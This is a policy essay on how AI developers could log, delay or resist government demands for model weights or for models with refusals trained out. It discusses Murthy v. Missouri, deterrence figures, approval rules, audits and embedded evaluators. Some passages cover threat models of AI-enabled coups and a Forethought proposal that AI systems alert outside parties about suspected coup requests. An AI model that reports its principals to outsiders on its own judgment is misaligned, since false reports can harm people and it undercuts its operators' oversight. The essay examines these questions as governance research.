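In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the plaintiffs had plenty of evidence of government pressure but could not connect it to what had happened to them. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. The lower court had allowed extensive discovery, the process in which each side must hand over evidence. It turned up some blunt messages, including one from a White House official who was unhappy with Facebook: "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it."

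The court held, by six votes to three, that none of the plaintiffs had standing, the right to bring the case. Because they wanted an order against future pressure, they had to show a substantial risk that officials would cause a platform to restrict their posts again. The best evidence would have been a past example. To establish one, a plaintiff had to show that a particular agency had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic *before* the platform suppressed his posts on it.

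If each platform had logged its contacts with officials and what it did after each one, the log would have filled some of the gaps that the court identified:

| Plaintiff | What the evidence lacked | Would a log have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana and Missouri | The date when Facebook acted against a state legislator's post | Yes |
| Three doctors | Contacts with officials that matched the platform and date of each restriction | Only if there were any |
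| Jim Hoft, owner of a news site | Whether Twitter suppressed an article listed on a federal agency's spreadsheet | Yes, but a private group had flagged the article |
| Jill Hines, a health activist | Proof that officials had caused restrictions that began before most of the contacts | Partly |

The log might have hurt some of the plaintiffs. For example, the court found no evidence that White House officials had ever communicated with LinkedIn, and a complete log with no entry for such contact would have been fairly strong proof that they hadn't.

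A harder problem is that the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. Facebook had expanded its rules on COVID-19 misinformation in early February 2021, before White House officials began talking to it. A log can establish the order of events, but it can't show what Facebook would have done if officials hadn't contacted it. The company could require staff to write down their reasons, but an employee who gave in to pressure might just cite company policy.

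Better records would also not have proved a risk of future injury. The contacts had mostly subsided by 2022, when Hines sued. The court noted that if the plaintiffs had sought compensation, tracing their past injuries would have been "the whole ball game". A log would have helped much more with such a claim, but American law makes it difficult to win damages from federal officials.

Three justices thought Hines had shown enough even without a log. Justice Samuel Alito argued that the White House had prompted Facebook to change its policies, and that those policies were at least partly why Facebook was still censoring Hines when she sued. The National Constitution Center quotes him as saying the pressure had "all the hallmarks of coercion".

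An AI developer could connect a government demand to its own response more easily than a platform could. Platforms remove posts every day, but developers rarely give anyone a copy of their weights, so a copy that leaves an hour after an official's demand has few other explanations. Connecting that copy to a later harm would be harder. If the government used the model to watch a journalist, she would have to show that this model, in this agency's hands, had harmed her, and the developer's log ends when the weights leave its control. The developer could easily trace its own loss, but it might have immunity for complying and little wish to sue.

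The Trump administration eventually settled with the *Murthy* plaintiffs in March 2026, according to The Daily Record's *US settles social media censorship case, bars agencies from threatening penalties* (2026). The settlement bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from threatening to punish platforms unless they suppress protected speech. The Louisiana Attorney General says her state can enforce it.

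The consent decree is a narrow reform. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* (2026), it covers five named platforms and exempts anything the law authorizes. It does not bind the White House, which sent some of the most aggressive messages, and it does not protect AI developers.

The Supreme Court's ruling still stood in 2026, but the presidency had changed hands. President Trump had condemned his predecessor's conduct in an executive order on his first day back in office, so his administration had little reason to keep defending it. Argentina likewise reopened its trials only after the politicians who had closed them had left power. A developer should therefore keep its log of government demands for longer than any one administration lasts, preferably for decades.

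### Does fear of exposure deter?

The possibility of a penalty might restrain officials even if few ever face one, but in the earlier example of 100 informal demands, the risk is too small to deter even the officials who made the least valuable demands. Those demands were worth 5 units to them, and an official who got caught lost 20. If the chance of a sanction is 3 percent, the expected loss is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6. Making the record more likely to survive raises the chance to 5.4 percent and the expected loss to 0.054 × 20 = 1.08, which is still well below 5. Exposure alone would deter these officials only if the chance of a sanction exceeded 25 percent (all figures are illustrative).

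The long delays in Argentina and Brazil weaken deterrence further, because a fifty-year-old official who expects to be tried in 42 years has little reason to fear the trial.

Research on human rights trials is more encouraging. In *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries* (2010), Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink collected data on prosecutions in 100 countries that had gone through political transitions and compared it with measures of repression, such as torture and political imprisonment, between 1980 and 2004. Countries that prosecuted officials tended to become less repressive, and prosecutions in one country seemed to deter abuses in others. Kim and Sikkink also compared trials with truth commissions, which expose abuses without punishing anyone, and concluded that both punishment and moral pressure contributed.

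The study is statistical, so it can't completely rule out that countries willing to hold trials were already improving for other reasons. It also concerns governments that came after a transition, so it is weaker evidence about a government still in power, which controls the prosecutors and may expect to keep controlling them.

In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018), Daniel Krcmaric found a serious drawback to accountability. After 1998, when British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet in London and governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court, leaders responsible for mass atrocities became about six times less likely to go into exile than before. Other leaders' likelihood of doing so hardly changed. Krcmaric argues that exile no longer protects guilty leaders from prosecution, so they have more reason to stay and fight.

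The two findings are compatible. In a later book, *The Justice Dilemma* (2020), Krcmaric argues that the threat of prosecution deters some leaders from committing atrocities but can prolong civil wars when leaders commit them anyway. If the same holds for milder abuses, a log of government demands would do the most good before an official breaks the law. Afterwards, the log would give him a reason to destroy it, seek immunity, or keep his opponents from taking office.

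### The leader and the official below him

A president who wants an AI model without refusals usually can't get it by himself. He needs a deputy to call the company, a lawyer to draft the demand, and an engineer to receive the files. These people gain much less from the demand than he does, and they can't pardon themselves.

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that the president values the model at 25 units, while the deputy expects only a slightly better career, worth 1. Each would lose 20 if punished. If a better log raises the chance of a sanction from 3 to 5.4 percent, the expected loss rises from 0.6 to 1.08. The deputy would then prefer not to go along, but the president's decision would not change.

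But if the deputy expects to lose his job for refusing, and values it at even 0.5, going along is worth 1.5 and he makes the call. The president can also promise him a pardon or replace him with someone who worries less. Exposure therefore restrains subordinates most when several of them have to take part and the president can't easily replace them all.

The Ford verdict gives subordinates some reason to worry. Sibilla, the head of security, got a longer sentence than Müller, who had acted as the company's president when his superior was away. That superior died in 1989 without facing trial. Leaders are often older than their subordinates, so when prosecutions are slow, they are more likely to die before trial.

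A log can also protect a subordinate official, because it may show who gave him the order. An official who knows the company will record his name when he calls has a good reason to ask his superior to sign the demand instead. The developer should tell officials about the log at the start of any contact, since it can't influence what they do if they don't know about it.

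## Are controls that a government can override still worth having?

Internal controls can delay a government demand, preserve a log and require a signature. All three depend on people outside the company, so the controls are worth most when somebody can still overrule the officials making the demand.

### Five kinds of pressure

The mildest pressure comes from an official who has no authority for his demand and whose superiors would stop him if they knew. An agency may also rely in good faith on a law that might not cover what it wants. A president may knowingly break the law while independent courts still function. In some countries, courts no longer rule against the government, or nobody enforces their rulings. A government, or a faction within it, may also send soldiers to take the machines.

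| Source of the pressure | Delay | Evidence | Formal process | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official without authority | Gives his superiors time to find out | Lets his agency discipline him | Usually ends the matter, because he can't produce a valid demand | The rest of the government has no wish to help him |
| An agency with doubtful authority | Gives the company time to ask for a stay | Supports the lawsuit | Makes the agency name a statute, which a court may accept | Both sides expect to obey the ruling |
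| An executive breaking the law while courts function | Can decide the outcome if a judge acts before the weights leave | May bring penalties, probably under a later government | Gives the judge something to review, though a president may sign without hesitation | Courts can still rule, but the executive may evade the ruling |
| A government its courts no longer restrain | Helps only if staff, the public or other countries can act | Helps historians and perhaps a later government, if copies are abroad | Achieves almost nothing, and may make the demand look lawful | Nobody at home can overrule the demand |
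| Seizure by force | Adds minutes or hours, which matter only if another institution can act at once | Proves the seizure, if an alarm reaches outsiders | Achieves nothing | Soldiers don't ask keyholders for approval |

Keyholders often can't tell whether the pressure on them comes from an honest mistake or an abuse. An official without authority will usually claim to have it, and in 2026 two courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon could lawfully blacklist Anthropic. A developer therefore has to use the same controls in both cases and expect them to fail in the worst ones.

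So far, AI developers seem to have faced mostly the milder kinds of override. In *Locked Down*, an essay on the US government's growing control over AI, Leicht writes that the administration told developers it would like a say in security decisions, though no law gave it one. By his account, officials stopped Anthropic from widening access to one restricted programme and told OpenAI to hold off releasing a series of models. The developers complied and "never call the bluff". If he is right, they are neglecting the control that works best against doubtful authority, which is asking for the demand in writing.

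Leicht expects officials to overreach after each frightening incident, retreat partway under criticism, and keep some of the new control, so that the pressure grows in steps. A developer may slow this down by asking for a legal basis at each step. If it instead agrees to requests by phone for several years, it will find it harder to start asking when the demands get worse.

### Forethought's case for safeguards that leaders can remove

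Forethought expects the protections it proposes against AI-enabled coups to reduce the risk substantially, even though a powerful leader could remove many of them. Its reasons also apply to controls a government can override.

One argument for these controls is that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if they happened to get an easy chance. If so, safeguards could prevent most attempts even though a determined person could remove them.

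Suppose officials have 100 opportunities to misuse a developer's models. Opportunists have 80 of them and determined officials have 20. If the controls stop 70 percent of the abuses by opportunists and 10 percent of those by determined officials, they prevent 58 of the 100 abuses. But if each abuse by a determined official does ten times as much harm as one by an opportunist, the controls prevent only about 27 percent of the total harm.

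There is good evidence that ordinary officials act opportunistically. FBI agents took "sneak peeks" at phone records largely because the telephone companies' employees sat in the same office. Even a determined state may have started as an opportunist. Leicht predicts that once the NSA sees new models before their release, officials will realize that they could intervene. This is a forecast, but it suggests that controls do the most good early, before a government gets used to having a capability and plans around it.

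Forethought also argues that safeguards become hard to remove once they are well established. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. An efficient safeguard is harder to attack, because nobody can plausibly say it slows research.

The first half of this fared badly in 2026. The Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could punish the company and buy from a competitor, so Anthropic suffered most of the harm. The second half is more useful against a company's own executives than against a state, because a chief executive who wants to abolish a two-minute approval step needs an excuse for her board, while a government with a legal order does not.

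A control is also easy to remove if nobody notices. An administrator may be able to lower a threshold from three approvals to one on a settings page. The developer can make removal harder by automatically notifying the board, and the outside witnesses who receive summaries of its log, of any such change.

The next part of the argument is that other powerful people may resist the removal of a safeguard that protects them too. They have to know about the removal, care about it, and have enough power to affect the outcome. The members of Congress and the customer who objected to the Commerce Department's order in June 2026 were too late to prevent the shutdown. Other powerful companies had reasons to side with the government. Amazon had reported the problem that led to the order, and OpenAI had its own Pentagon contract.

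Leicht thinks a stronger coalition could form between people who worry about AI safety and people who want AI to spread quickly, because both distrust a security state that controls AI. He also notes that the leading developers depend on the government's goodwill and will accept a lot of control to stay in business. The coalition may therefore not defend much, because its best-informed members are afraid of the government.

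Forethought's last reason for hope is that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful leaders have an interest in making such a seizure hard. A sitting government knows who holds power today, but its members will be out of office one day and may want protection from their successors. Legislators will probably find this argument more persuasive in a quiet year than during a crisis.

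These reasons make a good case for controls against officials who lack authority and agencies that might back down. The case for them against a state that has already decided to act depends almost entirely on the coalition.

### The case for doing without them

A critic could say that controls a government can override are worse than none. They persuade the public that the models are protected from misuse, when the companies must still obey the government, the most dangerous potential misuser. Companies and politicians can cite them as a reason not to pass laws that would bind the government. If one company refuses a government's request, the government goes to a competitor, while the careful company loses business and slows its own research. The controls are also useful because people are reluctant to carry out some orders, and that reluctance is lost as AI takes over the work of engineers.

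#### False assurance

A small amount of overconfidence can cancel out a control's benefit. Suppose a rule cuts by 20 percent the chance that any one copy of a model is misused. If the rule also makes the company comfortable enough to hand out 25 percent more copies, the total risk is unchanged, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

Outside review can create the same false comfort. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still largely control what outside evaluators see, which risks they investigate, and what they tell the public. Anthropic pays its first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has written an open letter objecting to commercial ties like these.

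A developer can reduce the problem by saying plainly that its approval rule won't stop a government order. It should repeat this whenever its board decides whether to store weights in another country or deliver them to an agency. This is only a partial solution because most of the public will never read the caveat.

#### Effort that should go into laws

Time spent on a company's internal rules might be better spent lobbying for a statute, which, unlike company policy, can bind the government. This is a real concern because American officials already treat self-regulation as a substitute for law. The law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation in favour of what President Trump called "tremendous self-policing".

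Leicht argues that when Congress acts late, in reaction to events, it often gives the executive more power, as it did with the Patriot Act after September 11, 2001. So he would rather have a minimal AI law soon than a better one later.

However, the people who build approval systems are mostly engineers, few of whom would otherwise be drafting bills. By running a control, companies also learn what a law would need to include. The objection is right that controls can draw political attention away from legislation, and that attention is scarcer than engineering time. A developer that cites its own controls as a reason for Congress not to act probably does more harm than the controls do good.

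#### A more compliant supplier

Suppose, for illustration, that four developers have equally good models, and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing an improper request from an official, independently of the others. The official can ask them one after another, so he fails only if all four refuse, and the chance of that is 41 percent. If one developer adopts rules that make it always refuse, the chance rises only to 51 percent. If all four adopt rules that raise their individual chances of refusing to 95 percent, it rises to 81 percent.

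A shared standard is worth much more than strict controls at one company. Developers could set this standard without a secret pact if each published the same requirement that governments put their demands in writing.

Even a shared standard can't cover models that anyone can download. Leicht notes that users can train the safeguards out of such models, so a government doesn't need a developer's cooperation to get one that won't refuse requests. If open models stay a year behind the best closed ones, the approval rule protects only the capabilities that open models still lack, or about a year's worth of progress. That protection could still matter a great deal if the newest abilities are the most dangerous.

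#### Slower research

Suppose, for illustration, that 400 researchers each request access to model weights twice a week, and each request takes 15 minutes from the researcher and 15 from the approver. The rule then takes 400 hours a week, equivalent to ten full-time jobs. If the same company sends weights to an outside party 20 times a year, and each transfer takes five keyholders two hours each, those transfers take 200 hours a year, about a hundredth of the time spent on access requests.

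Reviewing rare transfers carefully takes little effort overall, and those reviews provide most of the controls' protection against a government. The burden of everyday approvals has to be justified by the protection they give against ordinary thieves. In its work on government use of AI, Forethought concedes that rules that slow adoption could weaken a democracy against foreign competitors, and it prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly.

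#### Nobody left to refuse

In an illustrative case, retraining a model for a government once needed 30 engineers, each with an independent 5 percent chance of refusing or telling somebody outside the company. The chance that at least one would do so was about 79 percent. If AI agents do most of the work and only three engineers remain, that chance falls to about 14 percent. The approval rule is the same on paper, but the company has lost most of the people who might have made an improper demand public.

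Forethought suggests several replacements. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help anyone get around security, and configure them to alert independent outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup. Employees should keep their influence over AI development even after it becomes possible to replace them. Researchers at several companies could also individually pledge not to work on certain uses. Forethought thinks that individual pledges would avoid problems with competition law, and that researchers have unusual bargaining power now.

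These ideas are promising but untested against a government, and this objection has the weakest answer of the five. The government could order the company to train the refusals out, and the D.C. Circuit has already accepted restrictions trained into a model as grounds for a blacklisting. An AI system that reports suspected abuse will sometimes be wrong, which gives officials and executives a respectable reason to switch the feature off. The researchers' bargaining power will probably shrink as AI learns to do their work, so they should use it soon.

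### Who else would hear of an order?

The controls work through people outside the company, so a proposal to strengthen them has to ensure that someone outside learns of a government's order and that the same government would find it hard to silence that person.

| Proposal | Who outside the company would learn of an order? | Could the same government silence them? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review body for government contracts | Perhaps nobody, since its report goes to staff | Largely, through secrecy law |
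| Logs of government AI use as federal records | Auditors and members of Congress, though mostly about use | Partly, by classifying the records |
| Outside audits required by law | The auditor and the officials who receive the audit | Partly, and less easily if they are state officials |
| White House accord | An external auditor, if the order falls within the audit | Probably, since the administration oversees the accord |
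| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, if they notice or an employee tells them | Probably, if they work in the same country |

#### A review body inside the company

In 2026, a former Google DeepMind employee published a "red line and oversight framework" for government AI contracts. It would set up a seven-person body inside the company to check contracts against two limits, one on autonomous targeting and the other on profiling people not identified as suspects. The body could not block a contract. Its influence would come from a yearly report to all relevant AI staff on how often leaders overruled it. Leaders would also have to give the same staff 30 days' notice before weakening the body, including by cutting its budget.

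This would make it hard to remove the safeguard quietly, but no outsider would officially hear of an override. The framework covers contracts, so a binding order might never reach the body. Two or three members would have top-secret clearance and would give the others unclassified summaries. The framework asserts that the government has no authority to classify those summaries, but officials might disagree. If they threatened a member with prosecution and her lawyer thought the risk was real, she could stay silent.

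The design also aims to keep the body's findings under attorney-client privilege, so that a plaintiff couldn't demand them but the company could release them when it wanted to. This protects the company from lawsuits by weakening the evidence others could use to hold it to account.

The framework's rules on where models run are more useful. For contracts that touch either limit, the company would provide its models only on systems where it can monitor their use and suspend access within 72 hours. It would supply networks that have no outside connection only with models for narrow tasks such as translation, after engineers had removed other abilities. An agency would then rarely hold a full copy that it could later repurpose. The Pentagon would probably resist, since it objected even to Anthropic's offer to discuss exceptions by phone.

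#### Records and audits required by law

If a law made logs of government AI use federal records, the evidence would no longer depend on the company. Forethought proposes combining this with more staff for the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, and a right for whistleblowers in national security agencies to speak to Congress. It thinks such provisions could pass in the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to approve in some form every year.

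These logs would record how an agency used a model but might omit how the agency got it. To cover that, Congress could require agencies to tell designated committees within a week about any demand for model weights or for a model that doesn't refuse requests. The executive could classify the notice, which might prevent committee members from discussing it in public. But the executive can't dismiss members of Congress, and the Church Committee once voted to publish over a president's objections.

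Lawmakers could also require outside audits of AI developers. Leicht supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that provides for independent evaluators, and says a range of state bills also provide for them. A company's leaders couldn't cancel an audit required by law. If the auditor reported to a state, the people reading the audit would not answer to the president. A federal secrecy order might still limit what the company could tell the auditor, and Congress could override a state's audit law.

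Leicht adds that capable outside evaluators would weaken the argument that only intelligence agencies understand AI well enough to oversee it. He concedes that none of his suggestions is "government-proof" in the worst case.

#### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is entirely voluntary, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review the audits and make sure the company fixes problems. Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

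CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed, at a meeting on December 3, to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by January 31, 2027.

The accord might help with accidents, but it does little about government demands. Its controls are supposed to catch models that break into other systems or assist with weapons. A company that hands over weights under an order has no misbehaving model to report, so neither the auditor nor the committee would have a clear duty to investigate the handover. The administration also follows up on the companies' promises itself, so it is unlikely to be receptive to complaints about its own orders.

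Federal scrutiny could even work against the keyholders. Baker Botts expects a Federal Trade Commission investigation of AI companies to compel testimony and documents. The investigation is meant to examine possible harm to consumers, but through a broad demand for documents, officials might also obtain a developer's approval log, including the names of people who had refused.

#### Evaluators inside the company

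Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need the same access as employees, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. A government might also demand an unreleased model, and an evaluator who sees only released models would miss that demand.

Anthropic has gone furthest towards this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), it announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have office space, company hardware, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

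Six people with that access might well notice engineers removing a model's refusals, but they could easily miss a letter to the legal department. Anthropic keeps legally privileged information from them, so they wouldn't see its lawyers' advice about an order, although the order itself is not advice. They also can't see customer data, which would make it hard to learn how an agency was using its account.

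OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements the company signed with four organizations on November 16. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and METR's first assessment will cover one large training run. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. An evaluator assigned to one training run is unlikely to hear about a government order concerning a different model.

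Evaluators would most likely learn of a secret order from an employee, so it matters whether employees feel free to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. One of them wrote that his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, they would probably be even more afraid to mention a classified order.

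A government could also try to silence the evaluators. A secrecy clause might cover people who work on the company's premises with its equipment, and evaluators in the same country could face the same threats as the company's staff. Foreign evaluators are harder to threaten but easier to exclude. The June 2026 order, for example, would have immediately cut off a foreign evaluator's access to Anthropic's two newest models, though she could at least have told the public that her access had ended.

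Developers could build on one term of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. A developer could likewise attest every month that it had given copies of its weights only to recipients on an agreed list and had not removed a model's refusals for any government. If the developer missed a month, the evaluators would announce it.

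A secrecy order could stop the developer from explaining the gap, and a court might decide that its silence violated the order. Officials could also press the developer to keep signing. It would then have to lie to people who can inspect its systems, which would give its lawyers a strong reason to go to court instead.
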